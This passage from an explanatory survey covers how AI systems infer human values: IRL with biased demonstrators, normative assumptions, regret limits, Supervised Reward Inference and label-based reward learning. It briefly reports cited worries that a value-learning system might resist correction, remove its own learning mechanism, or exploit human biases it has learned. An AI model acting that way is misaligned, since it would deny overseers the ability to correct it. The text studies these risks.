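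Kim and colleagues checked the inferred foresight against questionnaires. On the street, more anxious people varied their foresight less, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for their game scores. Near a vehicle, people tended to look less far ahead on the street and further ahead on the highway. More impulsive people shifted more in both cases, but only the highway result was significant. Kim and colleagues suggest a better test, putting people under time pressure to see whether the inferred foresight becomes shorter.

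### Limiting the size of mistakes

An observer can also assume a limit on how much reward people lose through their mistakes, without describing the mistakes themselves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. The observer watches several people who share the same true reward function and sets a maximum regret for each. It keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit, so it ends up with a set of reward functions instead of a single one.

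Let D be how much more it is worth to the man to go into the doughnut shop than to walk past. If D is positive, he loses D on the 20% of evenings when he walks past. If D is negative, he loses the same amount on the 80% of evenings when he goes in. With a limit of 0.8 per evening,

0.2 × D ≤ 0.8, so D is at most 4

0.8 × (−D) ≤ 0.8, so D is at least −1

The range from −1 to 4 includes the 1.39 that noisy rationality gave, but it also includes negative values, which would mean that he is better off walking past. If a friend with the same values goes in on 30% of evenings and has a limit of 0.3, her behaviour implies that D is between −1 and 0.43, which rules out most of the positive values. Adding more people with the same values can narrow the range but cannot widen it.

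Whether the range contains the true value depends on the limits. If D is really −1 and the observer sets the man's limit at 0.1, the range becomes −0.125 to 0.5, which excludes the true value. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown, and suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually while checking how well the result performs. But checking performance requires some other evidence of what is good for the man.

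The range also always includes D = 0, which would mean that nothing he does makes any difference. Kim and colleagues choose the single reward function under which the observed people do best compared with a poor baseline policy, such as acting at random. This brings back the assumption that people mostly do what is good for them. The man and his friend go in on 55% of evenings on average. Their advantage over tossing a coin is largest when D is as high as possible, so this rule would give D = 0.43, which implies that they both like doughnuts.

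The method works well when people make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues simulated travellers on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, each of which led to another square. Each traveller knew how to use only one portal. They measured how much value an optimal traveller would appear to lose under the inferred rewards, where zero is ideal. This loss fell from 0.389 with one traveller to 0.043 with twenty. With a maximum-entropy method, which tends to assign high reward to whatever people do often, the loss barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550.

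In a second experiment, a small language model learned to judge answers to arithmetic problems from five simulated demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools. It rated a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method. Neither experiment involved people, and both gave each demonstrator a different area of competence, so that what one got wrong another got right. Observing more demonstrators won't help in this way if they all make the same mistake.

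### The options compared

Some small errors in a model of human planning have little effect on the inferred values, but others distort them badly. A program can also learn to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a planning model, but someone then has to supply examples of behaviour labelled with the correct rewards.

| Option | What it assumes | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
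| Noisy rationality | Mistakes are random, and better options are always more likely | Repeated choices, and a value for α | Reads a regular temptation as a preference |
| Named bias | The observer knows the kind of mistake and how the person deals with it | The same person followed over time | Blames the wrong bias, or predicts her well but can't tell what she would do without it |
| Planner learned from known rewards | She plans in the same way in all the tasks | Many similar tasks, some with known rewards | Her habits differ between tasks, or the network plans inaccurately |
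| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | She plans in the same way in all the tasks and is close to optimal | Many similar tasks | Large biases pass for values |
| Person who is still learning | Her choices or her estimates improve over time | A long record of repeated choices | Treats a lasting bias as settled taste |
| Foresight that varies | She has one reward function but looks different distances ahead | Detailed records of many situations | Predicts better without showing that the values are right |
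| Limits on regret | Nobody loses more than a declared amount, and all share the same values | Several people with different weaknesses, and a limit for each | Tight limits exclude the truth, and loose ones leave too much open |

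## Adding assumptions and evidence that favour one split

Every way of modelling a planner needs an input that can't be learned from behaviour alone, such as a decision about which habits count as biases. A normative assumption is any assumption that favours one split over another when both produce the same policy. In *Normative assumptions*, a post about regret, Armstrong describes two equivalent ways to build such an assumption into an algorithm. A developer can change the prior probabilities of the splits, or add a rule that shifts these probabilities whenever the person acts in a particular way, such as saying she regrets a choice.

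Armstrong concludes that normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function, rather than a means of discovering it. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (Armstrong, 2019) argues that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation we choose, not a fact about the world. A reader of the earlier post objected that this assumes moral anti-realism. A realist could reply that some normative assumptions are true and others false, even if behaviour can't show which. On either view, developers must get their assumptions from somewhere other than behaviour. Armstrong treats people's acceptance of the result as the test of a good definition, whereas a realist would treat it as at most evidence that the assumptions are true.

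### Why people understand one another

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people who agree about what others want must share normative assumptions, because the theorem applies to human observers too. Most people accept, to use examples from *Humans interpreting humans*, that someone who turns red, shouts and punches you is probably angry with you, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. The post suggests that people agree because they have inherited similar mental machinery for judging others, and tend to judge others with the same machinery they use on themselves. It therefore proposes the normative assumption that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about them.

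This explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't show that the assumptions are inborn. A child who hears "he's only shouting because he's tired" is being taught how to split behaviour. The problem for AI is that a machine may have neither the inborn assumptions nor the teaching. A commenter on the post notes that an outsider might not know whether an angry outburst was a tantrum, a joke or an act of war.

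### Regret and anger

Armstrong's worked example uses regret in the everyday sense, not the technical one. A woman receives either a sword or an iPhone, each with probability one half. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. Write g for how much more the sword is worth to her than the phone, and h for how much more she values saying "happy" than "unhappy". If she plans rationally, then

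h ≥ 0 after the sword, and h ≤ 0 after the phone

If she always does the opposite of what is best for her, both signs reverse. Neither case restricts g, because she didn't choose the gift and may enjoy saying those words. Assuming that her expressions of regret are sincere gives g ≥ 0. The second planner is still possible, but it now implies that she wants the sword, tries to lie about it and fails every time.

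The observer can learn more by letting her influence which gift she gets. If she tries to get the sword and then says she is happy with it, a rational planner explains both actions. A more complicated planner, rational about getting gifts but irrational about describing them, also explains both. A preference for simplicity couldn't identify the right split by itself, but it helps once the normative assumption is in place.

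However, someone thanking a formal relative may hide her disappointment, and a reader points out that some people might regret everything they do. Armstrong accepts that the assumption depends on context in a complicated way, and that without a good description of that context it loses most of the benefit of simplicity. He adds that other assumptions must balance this one, or developers would just create a system that minimises regret.

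Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example of anger. An observer has to assume that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Such assumptions seem so obvious that programmers correcting "obvious" errors or labelling data may add them without noticing. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* similarly warns that programmers who fix a "bug" in a value-learning system are often adding their own preferences.

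### Rankings and limits on irrationality

Some normative assumptions settle conflicts within one person. Gorman and Armstrong's examples include ranking moral values above tastes and removing a person's unconscious prejudices. Suppose a man enjoys veal, thinks eating it is wrong and orders it half the time. Ordering veal is a mistake if his moral values rank above his tastes, but if the ranking is reversed, the mistake is letting guilt stop him.

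*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes a more systematic procedure that Armstrong had already proposed in 2019. The procedure collects a person's simple comparisons between two options, along with the mental model she was using when she made each one. It then sorts the comparisons by level, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones, and combines them from the top level down. The results at each level can change how the procedure handles the next.

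Gorman and Armstrong think a complete handwritten list of assumptions would be "prohibitively complex". They expect developers to try some assumptions, see what the system does and revise them. Until the developers finish this process, the system has the wrong values, and a powerful system might resist further changes.

Other assumptions limit how irrational people can be. In a second post called *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong treats rationality mainly as a theory about what shouldn't matter. He considers three situations in which someone offers less for a product:

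- She has just heard an irrelevant low number. Armstrong calls this a bias.
- The seller has insulted her. This falls somewhere between a bias and a reasonable response.
- The seller has insulted her, and she knows that the whole exchange will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong considers a lower offer perfectly rational.

The change in behaviour is the same each time, but we think that strong emotions and public humiliation matter to people and random numbers don't. A comment on the post extends this to money pumps, which are repeatable sequences of trades that leave someone poorer each time. Economists use them to show that a preference is irrational, but a person might enjoy the trades and regard the loss as the price of the fun. To rule this out, an observer needs a view of what people care about.

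Observers also have to avoid assuming too much rationality. According to *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a superintelligent AI that could predict all human behaviour might still conclude that humans are fully rational, and "would not be wrong."

A limit on how much people lose through their mistakes excludes splits in which they get nearly everything wrong. It doesn't exclude the split in which a person wants whatever she does, since she then loses nothing. The limit may also fail to distinguish a reward function from its negative. For example, if salads are worth 1 and snacks 0, the woman who eats a snack when tired and a salad when rested loses 1 out of a possible 2. If the values are negated, she also loses 1 out of 2. Any limit that allows one of these reward functions allows the other, so the observer needs a further assumption, such as that tiredness makes people choose badly.

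### The poker example

The steps someone takes to reach a decision can provide evidence that the decision itself doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold, which means giving up the hand. She has three kings and two tens, which only four tens can beat. If Bob's cards were random, the chance that he had four tens would be 1 in 990, but he has been betting very confidently.

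Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have taken his confidence to mean that he has the four tens. In this situation the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and Alice is acting rationally under both. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each:

| | Alice wants the money | Alice wants Bob |
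|---|---|---|
| What she uses to estimate her chance of winning | Her own cards and those on the table | Bob's behaviour |
| When she calls | The chance is above 0.5 | The chance is below 0.5 |

An observer who could read the program Alice was following would know what she wanted. In practice, we might also watch her another time, when she knew Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already rely on many normative assumptions when we interpret such behaviour.

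The difficulty is knowing what the variables mean, which philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. The programs contain a number labelled as the probability of winning, but a brain has no such labels. If an observer took the number in the first program to be Alice's estimate of her chance of losing, the same steps would describe someone who calls when she expects to lose and who has badly misjudged her cards.

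The observer could test what makes the number change. If it rises whenever Alice gets better cards, it probably represents her chance of winning. This inference assumes that a signal represents what it tracks, which is a much weaker assumption than that Alice is rational. Internal evidence can therefore rule out many of the possible splits, if the observer can find the relevant signals. But the brain may have no separate part that works like a reward function, and the observer would then have to decide which processes count as a reward function.

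### Reflection, advice and trial

People who have thought about a decision, taken advice or tried the options are less likely to choose out of ignorance or haste, so their later choices may show their values better than their first choices did. This relies on the normative assumption that these experiences improve people's beliefs and planning without changing their values.

This is reasonable when someone tastes two coffees before buying a bag, but it fails when someone avoids heroin but would want it if they tried it. The observer needs to know which experiences inform a person and which change what they want.

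Advice raises a similar problem. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss manipulative adverts that lead people to buy a product. Under one split, the advert changed the shopper's values and she is still rational. Under another, her values are the same and the advert overrode her planning. Both splits predict the purchase. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in a situation where her policy loses a lot of value under her reward function. An observer can apply this definition only if it already knows the reward function, which the advice was supposed to help reveal. The definition also has no neutral default, so failing to make an irrational person rational counts as overriding her too.

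There may be no settled value for reflection to uncover. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences and that some of their values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common scale. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values and rationality can depend on how the question is presented, so an observer can't simply adopt them. To test for this, a developer could give similar people the same arguments in different orders. If their conclusions vary with the order, reflection is at least partly creating the preference. If they agree regardless of the order, that is some evidence of a stable value, though they may just share a culture.

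### Preferences that don't fit the model

Armstrong also lists preferences that are hard to divide between a planner and a reward function. One is a religious believer's wish to keep believing. She avoids sceptical arguments, but is sure her deity would protect her from doubt if she looked into them. She would probably give very different answers to "Do you want to doubt your deity?" and "Do you want to learn the truth?" An assistant that treated her faith as a false belief and corrected it would destroy something she values.

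Some people ride roller coasters because the rides feel dangerous, while believing that they are safe. People also care about how a situation came about, and resent an outcome that someone forced on them more than the same outcome reached freely. They may react more to whether things are getting better or worse than to how good things are. Some values, such as loyalty to a group, may make sense only in a particular kind of society.

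A developer can fit most of these into the model by making the states more detailed. A state could include what the person believes and how she got there, and the reward function could then depend on both. But changing her beliefs would then change her reward, so the observer could no longer assume that giving her accurate information helps her get what she wants. Armstrong says it isn't clear how much more complicated the model would have to be. Incommensurable values are even harder to fit in, because a reward function puts everything on one scale.

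### Inferring values from other values

Even if we correctly split everything a person has done into beliefs, planning and values, we would miss most of what she cares about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) notes that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had occasion to show it. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either, because a scorpion would threaten things the cousin almost certainly values, such as his health.

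De Font-Reaulx argues that many of our values are means to more basic ones, so an AI could infer a large number of values from a few. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about. For a single other outcome x, a simple version of that difference is

Impact(o, x) = expected value of x if o happens − expected value of x if o does not happen

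Both expectations use the person's own beliefs. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose that flu is worth −100 to her and staying well 0, and that she thinks vaccination lowers her risk from 25% to 5%. The impact of vaccination is then −5 − (−25) = 20. If the injection itself is worth −2, being vaccinated is worth 18 in total. If she were already immune, vaccination would be worth −2. An AI with this information could predict that she would also value a new pill that prevents flu. A standard IRL program might instead infer that she values being vaccinated for its own sake.

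This could help generalisation a lot, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity between splits. If Miriam valued flu at +100 and thought the vaccine raised her risk from 5% to 25%, the impact would again be 20. More evidence makes this explanation less plausible, since she would also have to believe that washing her hands spreads flu. But that argument assumes that she acts sensibly on her beliefs. Without this assumption, the observer could again negate both her planner and all her values, and the links between her values would still be consistent.

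The proposal therefore assumes that people pursue their ends rationally. De Font-Reaulx says that neuroscience provides overwhelming evidence that people calculate expected value, but this doesn't show how far their mistakes distort the result. He gives an argument and a formula but doesn't test them. He also leaves open whether an AI should serve values that rest on false beliefs. If Miriam drinks a herbal tea only because she thinks it prevents flu, the links between her values show that she would stop once she knew the truth, but they don't show whether the AI should bring her the tea in the meantime.

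### Robots that explain what they are unsure about

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tests whether a robot can learn more from people by telling them what it doesn't understand. In its example, a person shows a robot arm how to carry coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on the cup.

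They use a form of noisy rationality with a separate level of care for each aim:

probability of a movement ∝ exp(Σ care × importance × how well the movement serves the aim), summed over all aims

The demonstrations determine only the product of how much attention the demonstrator paid to an aim and how important that aim is to her. If she paid no attention to the laptop, her demonstrations are consistent with it having any level of importance. The robot looks for aims on which her movements vary widely, tells her which one is uncertain and asks for more demonstrations. It then assumes that she paid attention to that aim in the new demonstrations.

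In simulations, this generally recovered the true rewards faster than asking about aims at random. When the researchers added irrelevant objects, a language model first decided which objects a typical person would consider important. Relying on what a typical person would consider important is a normative assumption, and someone unusually concerned about the fruit bowl might never be asked about it.

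The researchers also had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. Before the participants gave new demonstrations, the robot did one of three things. The table shows how much these demonstrations improved the learned rewards on a normalised scale.

| Before the new demonstrations | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| The robot gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| The robot showed the movement it would choose | −0.016 |
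| The robot named the aim it was unsure about | +0.021 |

The difference is statistically significant, but it depends on how the program interpreted the demonstrations. In the third condition only, the program assumed that people were attending to the aim in question. Without this assumption, the result for that condition was −0.017, about the same as in the other two. When the researchers applied the assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation seems to have helped mainly by giving the program a good reason to make the assumption. People did say they had concentrated on the aim the robot named, whereas those who had watched it move often misidentified the problem.

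This is limited evidence for combining speech with behaviour, since the robot spoke but people answered only with movements. The researchers had also told participants that all four aims mattered, so the study couldn't test whether the method recognises when someone really doesn't care about an aim. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether an aim matters at all.

### A checklist for a proposed split

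A developer can find out which assumption determined the inferred values by removing the assumptions one at a time and seeing when the values change, much as Merker and colleagues did when they reanalysed their data. The developer can also negate both the planner and the reward function, and ask what rules out the resulting pair. If nobody can say, the assumption that rules it out is probably hidden in the code or the data.

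The developer should then ask who would reject the assumption and what would count against it. No observation can strictly refute a normative assumption, because someone can always defend it by changing another part of the split. But an observation can make it much harder to accept. If no observation could do that, the developer should present the assumption openly as a choice.

| Assumption that did the work | Who might reject it | What would count against it |
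|---|---|---|
| Expressions of regret are sincere | Someone brought up to be polite about presents | She expresses regret whatever she chooses, or only in front of certain people |
| Moral values outrank tastes | Someone who thinks his scruples are left over from a strict childhood | He rejects the ranking once he understands what it implies |
| People lose little through their mistakes | Someone recovering from an addiction | She loses more than the limit in tasks where her goal is known |
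| A brain signal represents the chance of winning | A researcher who thinks it represents excitement | It rises in exciting games that she is likely to lose |
| Reflection leaves values unchanged | A friend who thinks an adviser talked her into it | Her decision depends on which argument she hears first |
| She values something only as a means | Someone who values the same thing for its own sake | She still wants it after learning that it won't serve the end |

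## Learning values from labelled examples instead

An observer needs normative assumptions because it infers values from what people do. If people instead labelled outcomes as good or bad, a program could learn to predict the labels from descriptions of the outcomes, without a model of how people plan. The woman who eats a snack when she is tired can still say that a salad would have been better. A system trained on her labels could serve her salad even when she is tired, whereas a system that copied her behaviour would serve the snack.

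This argument is most convincing where people judge results better than they produce them. Most people can tell whether a house is comfortable, but few could design one. A system that rated houses as well as they do, but was better at design, could design them a better house than they would design themselves. It wouldn't need a theory of their mistakes as designers, because it wouldn't be learning from their designs.

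*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes a similar argument by analogy with image recognition. Programs learn to tell cats from dogs if they have enough labelled pictures, so it seems reasonable to expect that they can also learn the fuzzy concepts behind a user's intentions. The paper assumes this and does not demonstrate it.

### An early proposal and its difficulties

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) called this approach "inductive value learning". His imagined system uses a causal model of the world to predict the outcomes of its possible actions. It rates each outcome and takes the action that leads to the highest-rated one. Labelled examples adjust the ratings. Soares thought that writing down the ratings by hand would be difficult if not impossible, just as it is to write down a rule for recognising cats in a video.

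His main worry is cases unlike the training examples. He retells a well-known parable in which researchers train a program to find tanks hidden among trees. The program does well even on pictures they held back from training, but fails on new ones. They had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy day, so the program had learned to measure brightness.

The same could happen with values. Suppose the training set contains happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things are valuable when they say they are happy, and a system that followed this rule might fill the world with animatronic dolls that say so. Nobody would have thought to include such dolls in the training set with low ratings, or to test for them, so the system would pass its tests.

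Such a gap does more damage in a system that acts on its ratings than in one that only sorts pictures. Suppose the ratings are right for 999 plans out of 1,000 and far too high for the other. A test on randomly chosen plans would show 99.9% accuracy, but a system that searches for the highest-rated plan would choose the overrated one.

Soares would like the system to notice questions that its training data don't settle and ask about them. Taylor (2016) listed this as a research problem under the name "inductive ambiguity identification". It is hard for the system to know which questions matter. Soares imagines a system that spends one week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and asks whether people need brains only after the programmers have lost interest.

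He names two further difficulties:

- **The system's picture of the world may change.** Programmers who want diamonds might label outcomes by counting carbon atoms bonded to four others. If the system later adopts a theory of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find no "carbon atoms" anywhere, and the labels no longer refer to anything in its model. Soares calls this the problem of ontology identification.
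- **The system may resist further labels.** If it currently rates the dolls highly and predicts that more training would lower that rating, removing its own learning mechanism would lead to more dolls.

None of these difficulties comes from having to separate planning from values. But Soares notes that a system with a good model of people could probably work out that they care more about brains than about breezes. He therefore suggests that labels may not be enough, and that a system might use the labels to learn how to interpret people.

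### Supervised Reward Inference

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses labels in roughly this way. Its method, SRI, learns to infer what someone wants from their behaviour by training on examples in which the rewards are already known. SRI goes directly from behaviour to rewards, without the planner that Shah and colleagues trained on such examples.

The training data cover many tasks. For each task they contain some recorded behaviour and a separate set of states, each labelled with its reward in that task. The labelled states don't have to appear in the recorded behaviour. One part of the network, f, turns the behaviour into a list of numbers that summarises the task. Another part, g, takes this summary and a state, and predicts the state's reward. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

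loss = average of (g(s, f(behaviour in task k)) − reward of s in task k)², over all tasks k and labelled states s

Once trained, the network receives behaviour from a new task and predicts the reward of any state. A separate program then finds a policy that maximises this predicted reward. The behaviour can be a gesture or a failed attempt, because the loss does not require it to be a good way of getting the reward.

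Squared error has a useful property here. If the same behaviour goes with different rewards in different tasks, the prediction with the lowest loss is their average. Take the two men at the gym, who behaved identically although one would benefit from exercise and the other wouldn't. Suppose that half the people in the training data who behave like this resemble the first man and half the second:

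| | First man | Second man | SRI's prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 | −8.5 |
| Benefits afterwards | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Total for joining and exercising | 13 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Total for joining and going home | −1 | 1 | 0 |

An assistant that used these predictions would urge both men to exercise. The first would gain 14 compared with going home, and the second would lose 1. SRI can't tell the men apart any better than other methods can. But the labels show how common each kind of man is, and at those rates urging both to exercise is a good bet.

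Schwarzer and colleagues prove that SRI makes the best possible bet of this kind in the limit. As the number of training tasks grows, the predicted rewards approach the true average given the behaviour, and they do so in every state at once. A policy that is optimal for the predictions then comes as close as one likes to the highest expected reward that anyone could achieve from the same behaviour. The proof assumes that:

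- the new tasks and behaviour come from the same distribution as the training data
- the labelled states cover every state that the system could reach
- the network is able to represent the correct average, and training finds the settings with the lowest loss
- rewards are bounded, and either the discount factor β is below 1 or rewards stop after a fixed number of steps
- the sets of states, observations and network settings are compact (roughly, bounded and without gaps), and small changes to the network's inputs have only small effects on its output.

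The last step of the proof also limits the damage from imperfect predictions. If no predicted reward is wrong by more than δ, the estimated value of any policy is wrong by at most δ / (1 − β). The system might overrate its chosen policy by this much and underrate the best one by the same amount, so it loses at most

2δ / (1 − β)

With β = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, that is 0.2. The guarantee depends on the largest error in any state, so an average error of 0.01 would not be enough.

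An earlier version of the paper reports experiments with a simulated robot arm. The robot's hand had to move to a goal in the reaching tasks and carry an object to a goal in the pick-and-place tasks. Programs produced all the behaviour, and much of it would be useless to copy. In the "gesture" condition, the hand reached towards the goal without moving the object. In the hardest condition, it drew a circle around the mirror image of the goal.

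The researchers scored each method by how close the hand or object was to the goal on average, where 1 means at the goal and 0 means no closer than at the start. With gestures alone, SRI scored 0.82 on pick-and-place, compared with 0.90 for a system trained on the true rewards. Three imitation methods scored about zero, but they didn't have the labelled rewards, so the comparison shows how much the labels add rather than which method makes better use of the same data.

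The next table shows SRI's results in the condition with the misleading circles.

| Labelled states in training | Reaching | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000, from 80 tasks | 0.495 | 0.018 |
| 320,000, from 320 tasks | 0.866 | 0.768 |
| 12.8 million, from 1,280 tasks | 0.930 | 0.784 |
| True rewards used instead | 0.957 | 0.903 |

The best imitation method scored −0.93 on reaching, so it ended up much further from the goal than it started. SRI had learned from the labels that a circle on one side means a goal on the other. When the behaviour contained random noise instead, SRI's scores fell as the noise increased, because noise destroys information that a consistent mistake preserves. The current version of the paper also reports near-perfect results on the grid tasks that Shah and colleagues used.

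The experiments also produced a small version of Soares's problem. If the labelled states missed some region that the robot might explore, the inferred rewards could be wrong there, which would lead the robot to the wrong outcome. In the pick-and-place tasks, the network learned to predict the large bonus for success at the expense of the small rewards for approaching and grasping the object. This lowered the loss, but robots trained on the inferred rewards often failed to pick anything up. To correct this, the researchers had to change the mix of labelled states during training.

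### Where the missing information comes from

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about an observer who has only the policy, so SRI, which also uses known rewards, doesn't contradict it. Schwarzer and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason for collecting those rewards. Only the labels determine whether the network infers one set of values or the opposite set. If someone reversed the sign of every reward in the training data but left the behaviour unchanged, the network would fit the reversed rewards equally well and would then infer the opposite values from the same behaviour.

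The training data replace both the planner and the prior, because the network learns from them which behaviour tends to go with which rewards and how common each set of rewards is. If everyone in the data who walks to a closed café wants coffee, the network will infer that the next person who does so wants coffee too, even if she wanted a walk instead.

Known rewards are easy to get when a researcher assigns the task. A researcher who asks a participant to move a cup to a blue square can label every state by the cup's distance from the square. The labels may be slightly wrong, since the participant may care more about finishing early, but they are usually close because the researcher chose the goal and can pay people for reaching it.

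A person's own life has no such assigned goal. No record shows what a cigarette is worth to Bob, the long-term smoker, so a developer can't pair his smoking with a known reward. If the developer trained the network on assigned tasks and then applied it to Bob's life, this would break the assumption that behaviour is of the same kind in both. A man who plans sensibly for an hour in a laboratory may still visit the doughnut shop every evening, and the laboratory data would not show how he behaves when tempted.

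The developer could ask Bob to rate parts of his own life. Each rating is a label that records Bob's judgement, which may be biased or misinformed, and treating it as the true reward is a normative assumption. Gorman and Armstrong argue more generally that a program can't learn human values from unlabelled data alone. They say the learning "must be at least semi-supervised", meaning that some of the examples are labelled, and that those labels are normative assumptions.

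They express the reason as an inequality between two amounts of uncertainty:

H(R, p) > H(π)

H is entropy, which measures in bits how much someone would learn by finding out the answer. Many pairs (R, p) give the same policy, so knowing the policy leaves some uncertainty about the pair, and the labels have to remove that uncertainty.

A few labels can rule out many reward functions that fit the same behaviour. The five splits for the woman who eats a snack when tired and a salad when rested all fit her complete policy. If she says that a salad is better when she is tired, this excludes the reward for whatever she did, the negated version of her true values and the reward of zero everywhere. If she also says that a salad is better when she is rested, this excludes the penalty for whatever she did, leaving only the sensible reward function.

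This works only if her labels express what she values. An observer who thought she always says the opposite would infer the negated reward function. Countless other reward functions also fit both labels but assign different values to soup. Labels still have an advantage, because "she is right that salad is better for her" is a much more modest assumption than a theory of how she plans every meal, and she can discuss it with the developer.

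Gorman and Armstrong give another reason for learning values directly. A system that first learns people's biases to deduce their values from behaviour also learns how to exploit those biases. This danger is greatest while developers are still correcting the system's model of what people want.

### The cost of labels

IRL can draw on existing records such as Facebook's logs, which contain trillions of data points according to Steinhardt and Evans. Learning from labelled examples requires somebody to produce each label, and labels are most expensive where mistakes are most serious. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) points out that in medical assistance each label may require expert knowledge and careful judgement.

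Labels are sometimes easier to collect than data for IRL. Steinhardt and Evans also note that many people have little ability to use a computer, so developers can't learn their values from online logs. A developer could instead visit these people and ask them to label examples. If nobody has recorded suitable behaviour, IRL, like labelling, needs people to produce data on purpose, which can be more work than answering questions.

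Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) provide some evidence of this in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Their earlier robot asked people for more demonstrations of the aims they had neglected. The new one shows a person two movements and asks which is better. It keeps what it learned about the aims the person demonstrated carefully, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and chooses its questions to learn about those.

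In simulations, the rewards learned after five answers were on average 13.0% better than those from a standard method of choosing questions, and those learned after ten were 11.3% better. The largest gain was 30.8%. The method also recovered the rewards significantly better in a study with 12 people. The researchers could measure this only because they had told the participants what to aim for, so this study also used an assigned task.

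On a standard questionnaire, these participants rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8, compared with 31.7 for a different group who had guided a robot arm by hand in the earlier study. Overall workload was also lower for those answering questions (17.4 compared with 24.2), but that difference was not statistically significant.

Most recent work on reducing the number of labels concerns language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), choosing the pairs at random often wastes effort on comparisons that add little information. When labels are scarce, choosing each pair based on people's earlier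 choices gives better results.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report an especially large saving in labelled choices. Their program updates the reward model and the language model after every batch of choices, and collects choices on pairs where the reward model is uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a standard method that used 200,000. They expect a million choices to match a billion under the standard method, but this extrapolates far beyond the range they tested.

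A larger model trained on real human feedback made these choices in place of people. It scored each of the two answers, then chose between them by noisy rationality with α = 1. This simulated judge makes only random errors around a fixed set of scores, and it also evaluated the results. The experiment is good evidence that developers can learn such a judge's scores with a tenth of the labels, but it doesn't show that people's judgements follow the same pattern or that the scores match what anyone values.

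Developers can also get labels without asking people about each case. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes earlier work in which a language model judged answers by written principles, with results that one comparison found about as good as those from human labels. The paper's own method instead calculates a reward from the probabilities that a model gives to the words of an answer. Both methods save human effort but still depend on normative assumptions. The first relies on the principles and the model's reading of them, and the second relies on the assumption that word probabilities are a guide to quality.

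Schwarzer and colleagues hope that models already trained on large amounts of unlabelled data will further reduce the number of labels needed. This is plausible, because the labels would only have to identify a concept the model already has. But a small set of labels may fit several concepts equally well, such as "people are happy" and "people say they are happy". With fewer labels, it is more important to include cases that would be labelled differently under each concept.

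### When labels are enough

A developer does not need to separate beliefs, planning and values in human behaviour if the labels record the value itself, their errors are random, and the new cases resemble the labelled ones.

The labels record the value itself when somebody has set the goal, such as the robot's target position or the score in a game. They also come close when people rate an experience they have just had. If a woman tastes a coffee and says how much she enjoyed it, her rating depends very little on her plans or beliefs. Her rating of a pension scheme, however, depends on what she thinks the scheme will pay, so the label also reflects her beliefs.

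Random errors in labels average out. If each of a taster's ratings of a coffee is off by about 2 points in a random direction, the average of 100 independent ratings is typically off by only 0.2. But if she also rates every coffee 1 point too high because the person who made it is watching, the average will stay 1 point too high however many coffees she rates. More labels collected this way can't reveal the error, but ratings she gives in private might.

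The new cases must resemble the labelled ones in every respect that affects their value, including those nobody thought to record. A developer can test on whole categories held back from training rather than on random examples, for instance by training on ratings of hot coffee and testing on iced, but this covers only the categories somebody thought of. A program that chooses among the café's existing drinks will stay close to the cases people have rated. If it instead invents drinks to get the highest predicted rating, it will move away from those cases, so people need to taste and rate its inventions before the café relies on its predictions.

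## How errors of judgement enter the labels

A woman tells a shop's chatbot that she wants a television with an 8K screen, buys the one it recommends and marks the conversation as helpful. The advice may have been good. But she may have clicked "helpful" because she wrongly believes that the television has an 8K screen, because she wanted to close the chat window, or because she enjoys a friendly chat and cares little about screens. Labelling, like any other act, depends on the labeller's beliefs, reasoning and values, so her click alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

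### The model of the labeller in comparison learning

In RLHF, developers build the reward model on the assumption that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and α measures how reliably she picks the better one. This S-shaped curve is the logistic function, and statisticians call the formula the Bradley-Terry model. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

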